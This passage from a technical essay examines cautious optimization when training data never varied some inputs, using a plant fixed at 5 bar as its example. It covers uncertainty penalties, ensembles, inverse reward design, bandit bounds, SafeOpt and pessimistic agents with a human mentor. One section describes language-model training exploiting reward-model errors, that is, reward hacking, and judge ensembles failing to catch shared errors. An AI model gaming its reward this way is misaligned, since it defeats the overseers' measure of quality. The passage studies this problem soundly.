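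A buyer of such a model can check whether pressure really varied:

- The pressure column should vary within individual plants. If one plant always ran at 3 bar and another always at 7, pressure varies in the pooled data, but so does everything else that differs between the two plants.
- The outcomes should come from measurements. If a simulator produced them, the effect of pressure is whatever its programmers assumed.
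- The developer can retrain the model without the tasks in which pressure varied. If the prediction at 8 bar stays the same, it did not depend on them.

When the pretraining data are secret, the engineer can still run a weaker check. She can pick an input that did vary, such as feed rate, give the model only the runs in which it was nearly constant, and compare the model's predictions with the runs she left out. Good results show that the model contains some information about feed rate. To extend that conclusion to pressure, she must again assume that pressure is like the other inputs.

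### Surrogates trained on synthetic functions

Most engineers have no sister plants to learn from, so several recent methods generate synthetic tasks for training. In *ExPT*, Nguyen, Agrawal and Grover (2023) trained a network on 1.28 million random functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The network learned to use examples of each function to produce designs with a requested value. Given a few real records and a high target value, the trained network then proposes designs.

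*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) fits many Gaussian processes with different settings to the real records and uses their mean predictions as synthetic functions. It follows each function uphill and downhill from recorded designs to get pairs of good and poor designs, then trains a second model on these pairs to turn poor designs into good ones. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) generates similar paths, trains a surrogate to match the slopes along them, and then tunes the surrogate on the real records.

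These methods can work well. Fadhel and colleagues tested theirs using only the worst 1% of the records for the body shape of a simulated walking robot. The best design in those records scored 0.123, and the method found one that scored 0.960. Nguyen and colleagues trained on functions from one kernel and found good designs for functions from four others, including periodic ones, so the training functions do not have to match the target exactly.

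Some mismatches do matter, as the researchers found when they changed how they generated the synthetic functions. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Change | Task | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadhel and colleagues | ExPT's way of generating data | Walking robot | 0.960 | 0.701 |
| Fadhel and colleagues | ExPT's way of generating data | RNA design, third target | 0.450 | 0.518 |
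| Dao and colleagues | Kernel for rougher functions | Walking robot | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| Dao and colleagues | Kernel for rougher functions | DNA binding | 0.986 | 0.848 |
| Dao and colleagues | Settings fitted to the records | Walking robot | 0.965 | 0.940 |

The large drop for the walking robot is hard to interpret, because ExPT's procedure differs both in its functions and in the designs at which it evaluates them. The kernel comparison is easier to interpret. The same kernel change made no difference for the robot but lowered the result for DNA binding by 0.138, so a kernel that suits one objective can be wrong for another. Fitting the settings to the records gave designs that were worse by 0.025 than fixing them in advance. That gap is slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.023 with the fitted settings and 0.014 with the fixed ones.

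Dao and colleagues fixed the length scale near 1.0 for continuous tasks and 6.25 for discrete ones, with one value shared by all inputs. They report that values around these gave the best designs, but they scored those designs on the true objective, which an engineer with only old records cannot do.

Fadhel and colleagues state as their central assumption that a method should do well on the true function if it does well on average across varied functions that are similar enough to the true one near the records. At the plant, "near the records" means at 5 bar, where a function whose yield rises steeply with pressure can give the same values as one whose yield falls steeply.

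A further problem is that the synthetic tasks would also leave a constant input constant. Nguyen and colleagues evaluate their random functions at recorded designs plus a little noise, so every pressure would be close to 5 bar. The other two methods start from recorded designs and follow the mean of a Gaussian process. As the pressure moves away from 5 bar, that mean returns toward the average yield by the factor ρ given earlier. The slope of ρ at 5 bar is zero for every length scale, so a path that starts at 5 bar never leaves it. ROOT's 800 synthetic functions would therefore add no examples at other pressures. If the pressure column is centred, the surrogate of Fadhel and colleagues would finish training with its initial pressure weights unchanged, as an ordinary ensemble would.

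Dao and colleagues themselves urge caution in safety-critical uses, because relying on synthetic priors may introduce epistemic uncertainty that needs careful measurement.

### What data could have refuted the assumption?

Suppose a vendor offers the engineer a surrogate pretrained on a million reactions and promises that its yield predictions at 8 bar are accurate to within 2 points. She can ask what assumption connects the training data to her reactor at that pressure, and what data could have shown that assumption to be false.

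The vendor might answer that her reaction responds to pressure as similar reactions do. If the training set includes similar reactions measured at several pressures, the data could have shown that their responses differ widely, and the vendor can report how much they differed and whether that is consistent with an error of 2 points. If every reaction in the training set ran at a single pressure, no result could have counted against the assumption, and the million reactions give no support to the 2-point error.

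The hierarchical model assumes that the slope for pressure shares a scale with the slopes for the nine inputs that varied. The runs could have shown that those nine slopes do not share a scale, for example if one had been a thousand times the size of the others, but they could not have tested the assumption for pressure, which never changed. The assumption may still be true, and a chemist may have good grounds for it. Those grounds must include either experiments elsewhere in which pressure changed or a law that other experiments could have refuted, and the engineer can ask to see them.

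## How an optimizer behaves in unvaried directions

If the vendor has no such grounds, the engineer may still hope that a cautious search will protect the plant. A search that maximizes a lower confidence bound should leave the pressure alone if the surrogate is uncertain enough about changing it. What it actually does depends on two numbers: the slope ŵ that the surrogate predicts for pressure, and the standard deviation s of that slope. Suppose the prediction at 5 bar is μ₀, with a standard deviation of σ₀ that comes from errors unrelated to the slope. After a move of δ bar, the lower confidence bound is

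L(δ) = μ₀ + ŵδ − κ√(σ₀² + s²δ²).

For long moves, the square root is close to s times the distance. If the size of ŵ is greater than κs, the prediction rises faster than the penalty, and the search runs to the edge of the allowed range. If it is smaller, the search stops after

δ = ŵσ₀ / (s√(κ²s² − ŵ²)).

The two engineers in the first example both had a slope of 2 points per bar, κ = 2 and σ₀ = 1. For the first engineer, with s = 0.5, the search goes to 10 bar, the highest pressure allowed. For the second, with s = 5, it stops at 5.04 bar. The 400 runs determine neither ŵ nor s, so where the search stops depends on how the surrogate got those values.

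### A slope of zero and a wide prior

If the pressure column is centred and the prior for the slope has mean zero, then ŵ = 0 and every change of pressure lowers the bound. The search therefore stays at 5 bar unless some other gain outweighs this penalty, which is larger when the prior is wide. People who call uncertainty-aware optimizers cautious usually mean this behaviour.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a robot planner that works this way. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses a grid map. The robot gains points for reaching a target quickly and loses points for crossing grass. The engineer's training maps contain dirt, grass and targets but no lava, and she forgets that lava might exist. A robot that maximizes her reward function as written will cross lava whenever that is the shortest route.

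Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the reward she really wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward if the behaviour it produces on the training maps is good by her true standards:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ).

Here w lists the true weights of the terrain types, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The vector φ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows the written reward on the training maps. No path on those maps crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every reward she could have written, and the true weight of lava therefore drops out of the formula. If that weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior.

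The planner then draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and rates each square by the lowest reward any of them gives it. For a Gaussian-distributed weight, the lowest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule resembles a lower confidence bound with κ = 2.5.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robots had a lava feature, an input equal to 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava and the literal robot did substantially worse. In another version, each robot had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain during training, so the difference between their readings was an unvaried direction. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to targets that both sensors confirmed, while the literal robot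 could end up in the lava.

Anyone who builds a lava feature has already thought of lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested robots without one. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the engineer fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were about as good as with the lava feature. The averages of three familiar terrains can differ from one another in at most two directions. Lava could therefore differ from all of them in many other directions, where the training maps provided little information about the reward.

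Every method did much worse when the reward used the output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier had to assign each lava square to one of these categories, and it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square a target. Classifying the squares this way discarded the evidence that they were unusual before the planner could use it.

The success also depends on the prior. If the prior had allowed only small penalties for lava, the robot would have crossed it to take a shortcut that saved enough steps. A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. They expect the robot will need to ask its designer questions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, adds such questions and uses a cautious planner while the robot is still learning about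 unfamiliar features.

### A slope that depends on where zero is

When the input was always 1 and was not centred, the regression gave a spurious slope of 10 ± 7.1. With κ = 1, the lower confidence bound rises by 10 − 7.1 = 2.9 for each unit the input increases, so the search raises the input as far as it can. After centring, the slope was 0 ± 10, so the bound falls by 10 per unit in either direction and the search does not change the input.

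With κ = 2, the search would have stayed near 1 in both versions. In general, for an input that was always c, an average output of m and a prior standard deviation of τ, the search runs away if

κ < c·m / (τ√(1 + c²)).

When c is large, the right-hand side is close to m/τ, the average output divided by the prior's standard deviation. For the raw pressure readings it is 7.8, far above the usual values of κ. With κ = 2, the search goes to 10 bar, where the surrogate predicts a yield of 157% and the lower confidence bound is 137%. An engineer would notice an impossible yield, but could easily miss the same mistake in a quantity with no natural limit, such as profit. A wider prior would help in this case. Raising τ from 10 to 100 leaves the slope at 15.4 points per bar but raises its standard deviation to about 20, and the search then stays close to 5 bar.

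Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into a related problem. Adding a constant to a feature everywhere on the training maps does not change their posterior, because the constant changes the reward of every behaviour equally and cancels. Their inference therefore does not produce unsupported slopes of this kind. But their planner compares worst cases, which do depend on where zero is. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and the features are shifted so that the second action's features are all zero. That action then has zero reward under every weight vector, so it appears to have no uncertainty. The robot will choose it unless the first action is better under every weight vector in the sample. Shifting the features so that the first action's are all zero would give that action the same advantage.

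They solve this by measuring rewards relative to a reference point. They tried three reference points, and the average features on the training maps worked best. They think this was because the test maps still had paths similar to those on the training maps. The equivalent at the plant is to subtract 5 from the pressure column.

### Slopes left over from the initial weights

Centring the inputs does not remove every false slope from an ensemble, because the average of a few frozen random weights is rarely zero. Young's result makes it possible to calculate when a search will follow that average despite the penalty.

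Suppose there are M linear models, k unvaried directions and an initial standard deviation of α. In any single direction, the average of the M weights has a standard deviation of α/√M. The averaged slope has k such components, so its length is about

α√(k/M).

The members' disagreement along the averaged slope is about α, as it is in any other direction, because for Gaussian weights the deviations from the average are independent of the average itself. The lower confidence bound therefore rises along the averaged slope if

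α√(k/M) > κα, which means k > κ²M.

With five members and κ = 2, the penalty fails once there are more than 20 unvaried directions, regardless of the scale α of the initial weights, which cancels. The slope is unrelated to the true objective, so the move is as likely to make the design worse as better.

If pressure is the only unvaried direction, the penalty usually works, and the search diverges in only about 1% of such ensembles. But real records can have many constant columns and constant combinations of columns.

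The limit of 20 is also too generous, because it assumes that the search moves straight along the averaged slope. A search that climbs the lower confidence bound will turn toward directions in which the members agree. Requiring five slopes to be equal imposes only four conditions, so with five or more unvaried directions there is always one in which all five predictions rise at the same rate. The disagreement in that direction is zero, so no value of κ will stop the search.

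The table gives typical values for five members and κ = 2, in multiples of α. The last row corresponds to the earlier example of inputs with 784 entries that vary in only 28 dimensions.

| Unvaried directions | Averaged slope | Averaged slope minus penalty | Slope where all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | none |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
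| 756 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 12.3 |

For these models, an exact posterior with a zero-mean prior would have an average slope of zero in every unvaried direction. The failure comes from approximating that posterior with only a few members. The fixed random networks of Osband and colleagues do not prevent it, because they replace α with a chosen τ, which cancels in the same way. Adding members does help. Young's test ensembles had 256 members and 40 unvaried directions, so a penalty with κ = 2 would have been enough to prevent the failure, but few engineers can afford to train 256 large networks. Copies branched from a common parent are the worst choice, because they share the same frozen weights. Their averaged slope has length α√k, and they have no disagreement to penalize, even when there is only one unvaried direction.

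Other ways of being cautious with an ensemble have similar limits. One of the two described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the lowest prediction of any member, which prevents over-optimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate. With one unvaried direction, the random slopes of five members all have the same sign in 1 ensemble out of 16, and moving in the direction in which they all increase raises even the lowest prediction. With three unvaried directions, the chance that some move raises all five predictions is 11 in 16, and with five, such a move always exists.

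The other method subtracts λ times the variance of the predictions. Since variance grows with the square of the distance, a search along the averaged slope always moves and then stops after a distance of √(k/M)/(2λα). By then its score has risen by k/(4λM), regardless of α. Smaller initial weights (a smaller α) therefore make the search go farther for the same gain in score.

### No slope and no disagreement

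Melamed and colleagues point out that weight decay has the same effect on the frozen weights as starting them smaller. The averaged slope and the disagreement shrink together, so the limit of κ²M does not change during training. After enough steps, the slope and the disagreement are both close to zero.

Changing the pressure then neither raises nor lowers the objective, so nothing keeps the search at 5 bar. Suppose the engineer includes the cost of electricity in the objective, and running at 1 bar would save as much money as one extra point of yield would earn. For the earlier ensemble with pressure in tenths of a bar, the penalty for moving to 1 bar with κ = 2 is 40 points at the start of training, 3.3 after 50,000 steps and 0.27 after 100,000. The search therefore moves to 1 bar if she trains the ensemble for 100,000 steps, but not if she stops at 50,000. At 1 bar the reaction might almost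 stop, yet all five members predict nearly the same yield as at 5 bar.

Some searches would change the pressure even if doing so saved nothing. An evolutionary search makes random changes to all the inputs and keeps the designs with the best scores. If pressure has no effect on the score, its value drifts at random. This drift can happen with any surrogate whose prior gives unvaried inputs almost no effect on its predictions, such as a Bayesian neural network with the EmpCov prior.

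A method by Fu and Levine (2021) might give a warning here. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method assigns several possible outcomes to each design that the search considers and trains a separate model on each outcome. At the plant, one model would be trained on a high yield at 1 bar and another on a low yield. Both could fit the 400 runs equally well, because a single invented point at 1 bar is enough to change the slope for pressure. The models' predictions at 1 bar would differ widely unless weight decay was strong enough to hold the slope near zero. The size of the difference would still depend on the outcomes the engineer chose and on the training settings.

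### Uncertainty penalties in offline design

Researchers could easily set up a direct test of these calculations. They could train a surrogate on data in which one input never changed, let the search vary that input, and measure the designs the search proposes. None of the following studies does this, but they show what uncertainty penalties achieve under ordinary conditions.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*. They trained a surrogate model on simulations of 1,420 airfoils, the cross-sections of aircraft wings. To find shapes with less drag, they ran an evolutionary search five times from each of three starting shapes, with and without an uncertainty penalty, then checked the chosen designs with full simulations. The table shows the average reduction in drag, in counts (one count is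 a drag coefficient of 0.0001).

| Starting shape | No penalty: predicted | No penalty: actual | Penalty: predicted | Penalty: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Second | 19.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Third | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.6 | 87.5 |

They calculated that the penalty made the actual reduction 1.47 times as large on average and cut the surrogate's error on the chosen designs by 39.6%. Without the penalty, the prediction errors grew as the search went on. This is good evidence that a penalty can keep a search away from errors that the surrogate's uncertainty reflects.

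In the airfoil study by Yang and colleagues, the search could change only the airfoil's shape, which varied widely in the training data, so the study is not evidence about unvaried directions. The simulations held some conditions constant, such as the air temperature, but the search could not change them. The first starting shape lay outside the training data, yet the surrogate's errors there were not much larger than elsewhere. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's other inputs, which included a new simulation of each candidate under cruise conditions, but an engineer with only old records has no comparable input.

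Yang and colleagues also adjusted their uncertainty estimates until the 90% intervals contained 90% of the training outcomes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly raise the weight of the penalty until the bound covers a target share of the outcomes in a validation set. Neither adjustment could correct the uncertainty about pressure at the plant, because with a centred column the slope's standard deviation doesn't affect any interval the engineer could check. Lyu, Li and colleagues didn't face this problem in their tests because they generated their data by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads every input's values across its whole range.

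Protein design comes closer to the case of a constant input. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and in a typical collection of mutants, most members keep the original amino acid at most positions. In *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025) penalized the standard deviation of a Gaussian process. On fluorescent protein data, the penalty reduced the number of pathological designs, and the method also found antibodies that bind their target more strongly. But a count of pathological designs does not separate changes at positions that rarely mutated from those at positions that never did. For a position that never mutated, the penalty would depend on the kernel's settings, as it does for pressure.

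*Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026) presents a method for choosing among DNA sequences that encode the same protein but lead cells to make different amounts of it. The method maximizes a lower confidence bound from an ensemble of ten networks. The paper cites the ensemble's standard deviation on the sequences produced for nine antibodies as confirmation that the search stayed near the training data. But the search penalized this standard deviation, so we would expect it to be low whether or not the sequences resembled the training data.

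Qian and colleagues tested a new method that uses an uncertainty-aware surrogate to build paths from poor designs to better ones. The method had the best average rank among 25 methods on five standard design tasks. It also includes a new way of generating candidates and a step that keeps them diverse, so the ranking does not show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

### Uncertainty penalties in learned reward models

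Developers of language models face a similar problem. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much they would like a new one. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a surrogate for human judgment, and the training can exploit its errors.

The unvaried directions here are likely to be combinations of features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives, and that reward models can learn to favour length or particular keywords regardless of quality. If good answers in the data were always long and poor ones always short, the data could not show whether people cared about quality or length, the same ambiguity as with the robot's two sensors.

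Models trained on the same preferences can disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward heads, the final layers that turn a language model's internal features into a score. All ten used the same underlying model and the same data, yet the variance between their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four sets of test answers. Each head had 2,048 trainable weights. If the heads are linear, the earlier calculation applies to them directly. With κ = 2, the penalty would fail with more than 40 unvaried directions if the search follows the averaged slope, and with only ten if it climbs the bound itself. We can't tell from the measured variance how many such directions there were, because heads can also disagree for other reasons.

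Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit. If all the judges in an ensemble overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that much better and the judges were right. Detecting the shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality or an additional assumption. An ensemble after long weight decay is an extreme example, because all its members make the same error at 1 bar.

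Their theory also covers a search that picks whichever of K answers has the highest average score across judges. The upper bound on how much that score overstates the answer's quality grows in proportion to √(log K), so it is 58% higher for 32 answers than for 4. Averaging over more judges lowers the bound only to the extent that the judges' errors are independent.

They tested several ways of combining five judges on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave 12 correct answers. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty gave 13, a difference well within chance. The penalty also left the chosen answer's score more overstated than the plain average did. Using five judges instead of one modestly increased the number of correct answers and reduced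 the overstatement.

The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could have missed a real benefit from the penalty. Afrin and Shihab also did not check which features were constant in the judges' training data, so an error shared by all five judges could have come from an unvaried direction or from many other causes.

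## What proofs of safety for cautious optimizers assume

Small experiments leave doubt about whether a cautious search is safe, so some researchers have tried to prove that it is. Their theorems cover inputs unlike any in the data, including those reached by moving in directions the data never varied. The data don't limit how large the effect of such a move can be, so each proof has to assume a limit.

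### A limit on the size of the slopes

Many of the proofs build on work about *linear bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. An action is a list of numbers x, and its average reward is θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector of slopes. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, estimate θ by least squares with a penalty of λ on its squared length. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted reward of any action x is at most

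√(xᵀV⁻¹x) · [R·√(2 log(D/δ)) + √λ·S].

The matrix V is λI plus the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the actions tried so far, and R is the size of the noise. D is the square root of det V/det(λI), which starts at 1 and grows with the data. S is an upper limit on the length of θ and has to be known in advance.

Now let the actions be the plant's centred settings, and let v be the pressure direction, with length one. Every run has v·xᵢ = 0, so Vv = λv and the first factor is 1/√λ. The limit on the error in the pressure slope is therefore

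(R/√λ)·√(2 log(D/δ)) + S.

The estimated slope for pressure is zero, so the interval stretches at least from −S to S. The assumption already placed the slope in that range, because no component of a vector is longer than the vector itself. The theorem therefore doesn't narrow the range of possible slopes for pressure.

To see how much weaker, we can ignore the intercept and suppose the other three inputs are uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. The noise is 2 points of yield, λ = 1, δ = 5% and S = 10.

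| Runs at 5 bar | Interval for the feed-rate slope | Interval for the pressure slope |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ± 0.99 | ± 19.8 |
| 4,000 | ± 0.33 | ± 21.1 |
| 40,000 | ± 0.11 | ± 22.3 |

More runs widen the pressure interval because the theorem uses a single multiplier to cover all directions at once. That multiplier grows as data accumulate, and nothing offsets its growth in the pressure direction.

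The runs can show that S is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the three measured slopes had a combined length of 12, S = 10 would be wrong. If their combined length is 3, the pressure slope could still be 9, which is consistent with S = 10, or 90, which is not.

This matters less in a bandit problem, because the learner can try any action. The algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues picks the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, so it tends to try actions with wide intervals. After n trials of a unit move along v, the part of the bound that comes from S shrinks to S·√(λ/(λ + n)), or a tenth of S after 99 trials with λ = 1. An engineer with only old records can't run those trials, so that part stays at S.

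Newer versions of the bound keep the assumption. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses it with λ = 1 and the same S. *Spectral bandits* (2026) replaces λI with a general matrix Λ and assumes a limit C on the slope vector's length as measured by Λ. In an unvaried direction that Λ multiplies by ℓ, the slope can be at most C/√ℓ, and the interval extends at least that far on each side. An engineer could use this to assume a tight limit for one constant input and a loose one for another, but the runs would not help her choose either limit.

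### Pessimism about old records

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on records of past decisions without letting it try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study an agent that makes H decisions in a row, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their method works backwards from the last decision. At each step it predicts the total remaining reward of every action by penalized least squares on d features of the situation and the action. It then subtracts β times an uncertainty term from each prediction, replaces any negative result with zero, and picks the action with the highest result.

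The uncertainty term has the same form as the first factor in the bandit bound. Jin and colleagues point out that this term is also the standard deviation of a Gaussian posterior, so the method maximizes a lower confidence bound with κ = β.

The guarantee is called "assumption-free" because it does not require the records to cover every situation and action. The problem definition still includes other assumptions. The average reward must be linear in the features, and its vector of slopes must have length at most √d, which takes the place of S.

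Their theorem limits how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The limit is 2β times the sum of the uncertainty terms along the best policy's path, with

β = c·d·H·√(log(2dHK/ξ)),

where K is the number of recorded sequences, ξ is the allowed probability of failure and c is a constant. Suppose the best policy makes a unit move in an unvaried direction at one step. The uncertainty term for that step is 1, so the limit is at least 2β, which exceeds H unless c is very small. But no policy can lose more than H, because there are H rewards and each lies between 0 and 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the loss.

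Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm that has only the records can do better than their method by more than factors of d and H. Their method is also cautious in the way an engineer would want, since it gives an action far outside the records a value of zero, and the agent avoids that action whenever another action has a positive value.

The meaning of zero depends on how the engineer defines the reward. If zero means a run with no product, the method values an explosion at 8 bar no lower than a wasted batch. When the recorded settings also have a pessimistic value of zero, they tie with 8 bar, and nothing in the method keeps the agent at 5 bar.

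### A limit on steepness

*Safe Bayesian optimization* takes new measurements only at settings where the outcome should stay above a safety threshold. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes its uses, including tuning robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

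SafeOpt starts from a few settings that someone already knows to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process and computes a lower bound on the outcome at each safe setting. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change with distance. A new setting counts as safe if, for some setting already in the safe set,

lower bound − L × distance ≥ threshold.

The algorithm then measures the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and repeats the process with the new result.

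Suppose the plant must keep its yield above 70%, the lower bound on the yield for the best settings at 5 bar is 78%, and the engineer sets L at 4 points per bar. SafeOpt may then raise the pressure by 2 bar in one step. If the yield is actually 80% at 5 bar and falls by 10 points per bar, it will be 60% at 7 bar. The 400 runs fit either rate of change equally well.

The lower bound relies on a second limit. SafeOpt computes it as a lower confidence bound, with a penalty weight β that the theory sets to B plus a term for noise. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a measure of how large and how wiggly a function is compared with what the kernel favours. For a function built by adding up kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is

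‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If the norm is at most B, the function stays within B·s of zero, where s is the kernel's standard deviation. At a pressure many length scales away from 5 bar, the mean is zero and the reported standard deviation is s, so the interval is at least ± B·s, which repeats the assumption, as the linear bound did.

No amount of data from 5 bar can confirm B. Subtracting the right multiple of a kernel bump centred at 5 bar from the matching bump at 8 bar gives a function that is zero everywhere on the 5-bar slice. Adding any multiple of this function to the true yield changes none of the recorded outcomes, and the norm grows without limit as the multiple grows. A similar construction works in the gaps between measurements, even when every input has varied.

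As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, defined between −2 and 2. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, all at inputs between 0 and 1, and checked whether the function stayed inside the interval computed with β = 2 over the whole range. On average, it left the interval in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, though the number varied greatly between functions. Three quarters of the range had no measurements, so the experiment mostly tested the interval outside the support of the data.

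They also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, with β = 2 and a correct Lipschitz constant. It measured at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

Using the theoretical β restores the guarantee, but requires knowing the limit B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that such a limit cannot currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge, so SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on one cannot be guaranteed safe in practice.

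Fiedler and colleagues respond with LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety does not depend on B. It takes a measured outcome and subtracts the largest possible measurement error, E, and L times the distance. This is an improvement because L has a meaning that people in the field can discuss. A chemist may have an informed opinion on whether the yield could fall by more than 4 points per bar, but would have no idea whether the yield function's norm exceeds 10.

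The chemist still has to supply the assumption about pressure. There are methods for estimating L from data, but Fiedler and colleagues reject them for this purpose because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

### Estimating the limit from data

Some researchers have tried to estimate B from the measurements anyway. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed a method, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) added a proof that the resulting search is safe. The 2025 algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculates each one's norm, and sets B near the top of these values. As measurements fill the space, the random functions become more alike and B gets tighter.

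In tests of the method on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, B was too low only twice. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements when given B = 1 and failed to find the optimum when given B = 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. The researchers also used this algorithm to tune the controller of a real pendulum, and all 30 experiments were safe.

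The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the true function and makes their setting essentially Bayesian. Away from the measurements, they build the random functions from kernel bumps with heights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For the plant, that range would determine how much the yield could change at 8 bar, much as τ did in the regression.

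They also give a reason to doubt that safe measurements show how a system behaves elsewhere. In their example, a system's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the system slowly returns to equilibrium, and with 1.0001 it moves further and further away. A reactor could likewise respond only mildly to every change the operators have made and then become unstable at a slightly higher pressure.

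### Expecting the worst from anything new

Cautious methods can also rely on a prior broad enough to include disasters that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from actions. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models. (This β is a probability, unlike the multipliers above.)

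The agent also has a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action for it. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

The main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened and that a program with limited computing time can recognize. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The proof has four steps.

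1. Let μ be the true world. For each event E, the collection also contains a rival, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
2. Until E happens, both models give every observation the same probability. Their odds therefore stay at the prior value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ), where w is the prior probability of a model.
3. While the posterior probability of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent's set must include it. Any policy that would cause E now has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.
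4. The probability of μ_E could still become too small if the probability of μ did. Bad luck with the observations can make the true model look unlikely, but the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

Together these steps give a probability of safety of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)).

The second step uses the equal-odds argument from the exactly solvable models, this time in favour of safety. The agent cannot become convinced that 8 bar is harmless from good results at 5 bar, however many it sees.

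The guarantee requires a β extremely close to 1. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description, and the true world has prior probability w(μ) = 0.5. An event that takes 20 bits to describe has c_E = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For a 95% guarantee, 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.5, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

| Extra bits needed to describe E | c_E | Largest 1 − β for a 95% guarantee |
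|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻³² |

Even with β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number for a 20-bit event and so guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true world becomes more probable before the agent takes over. In this example, that could at most double w(μ) and would not change c_E.

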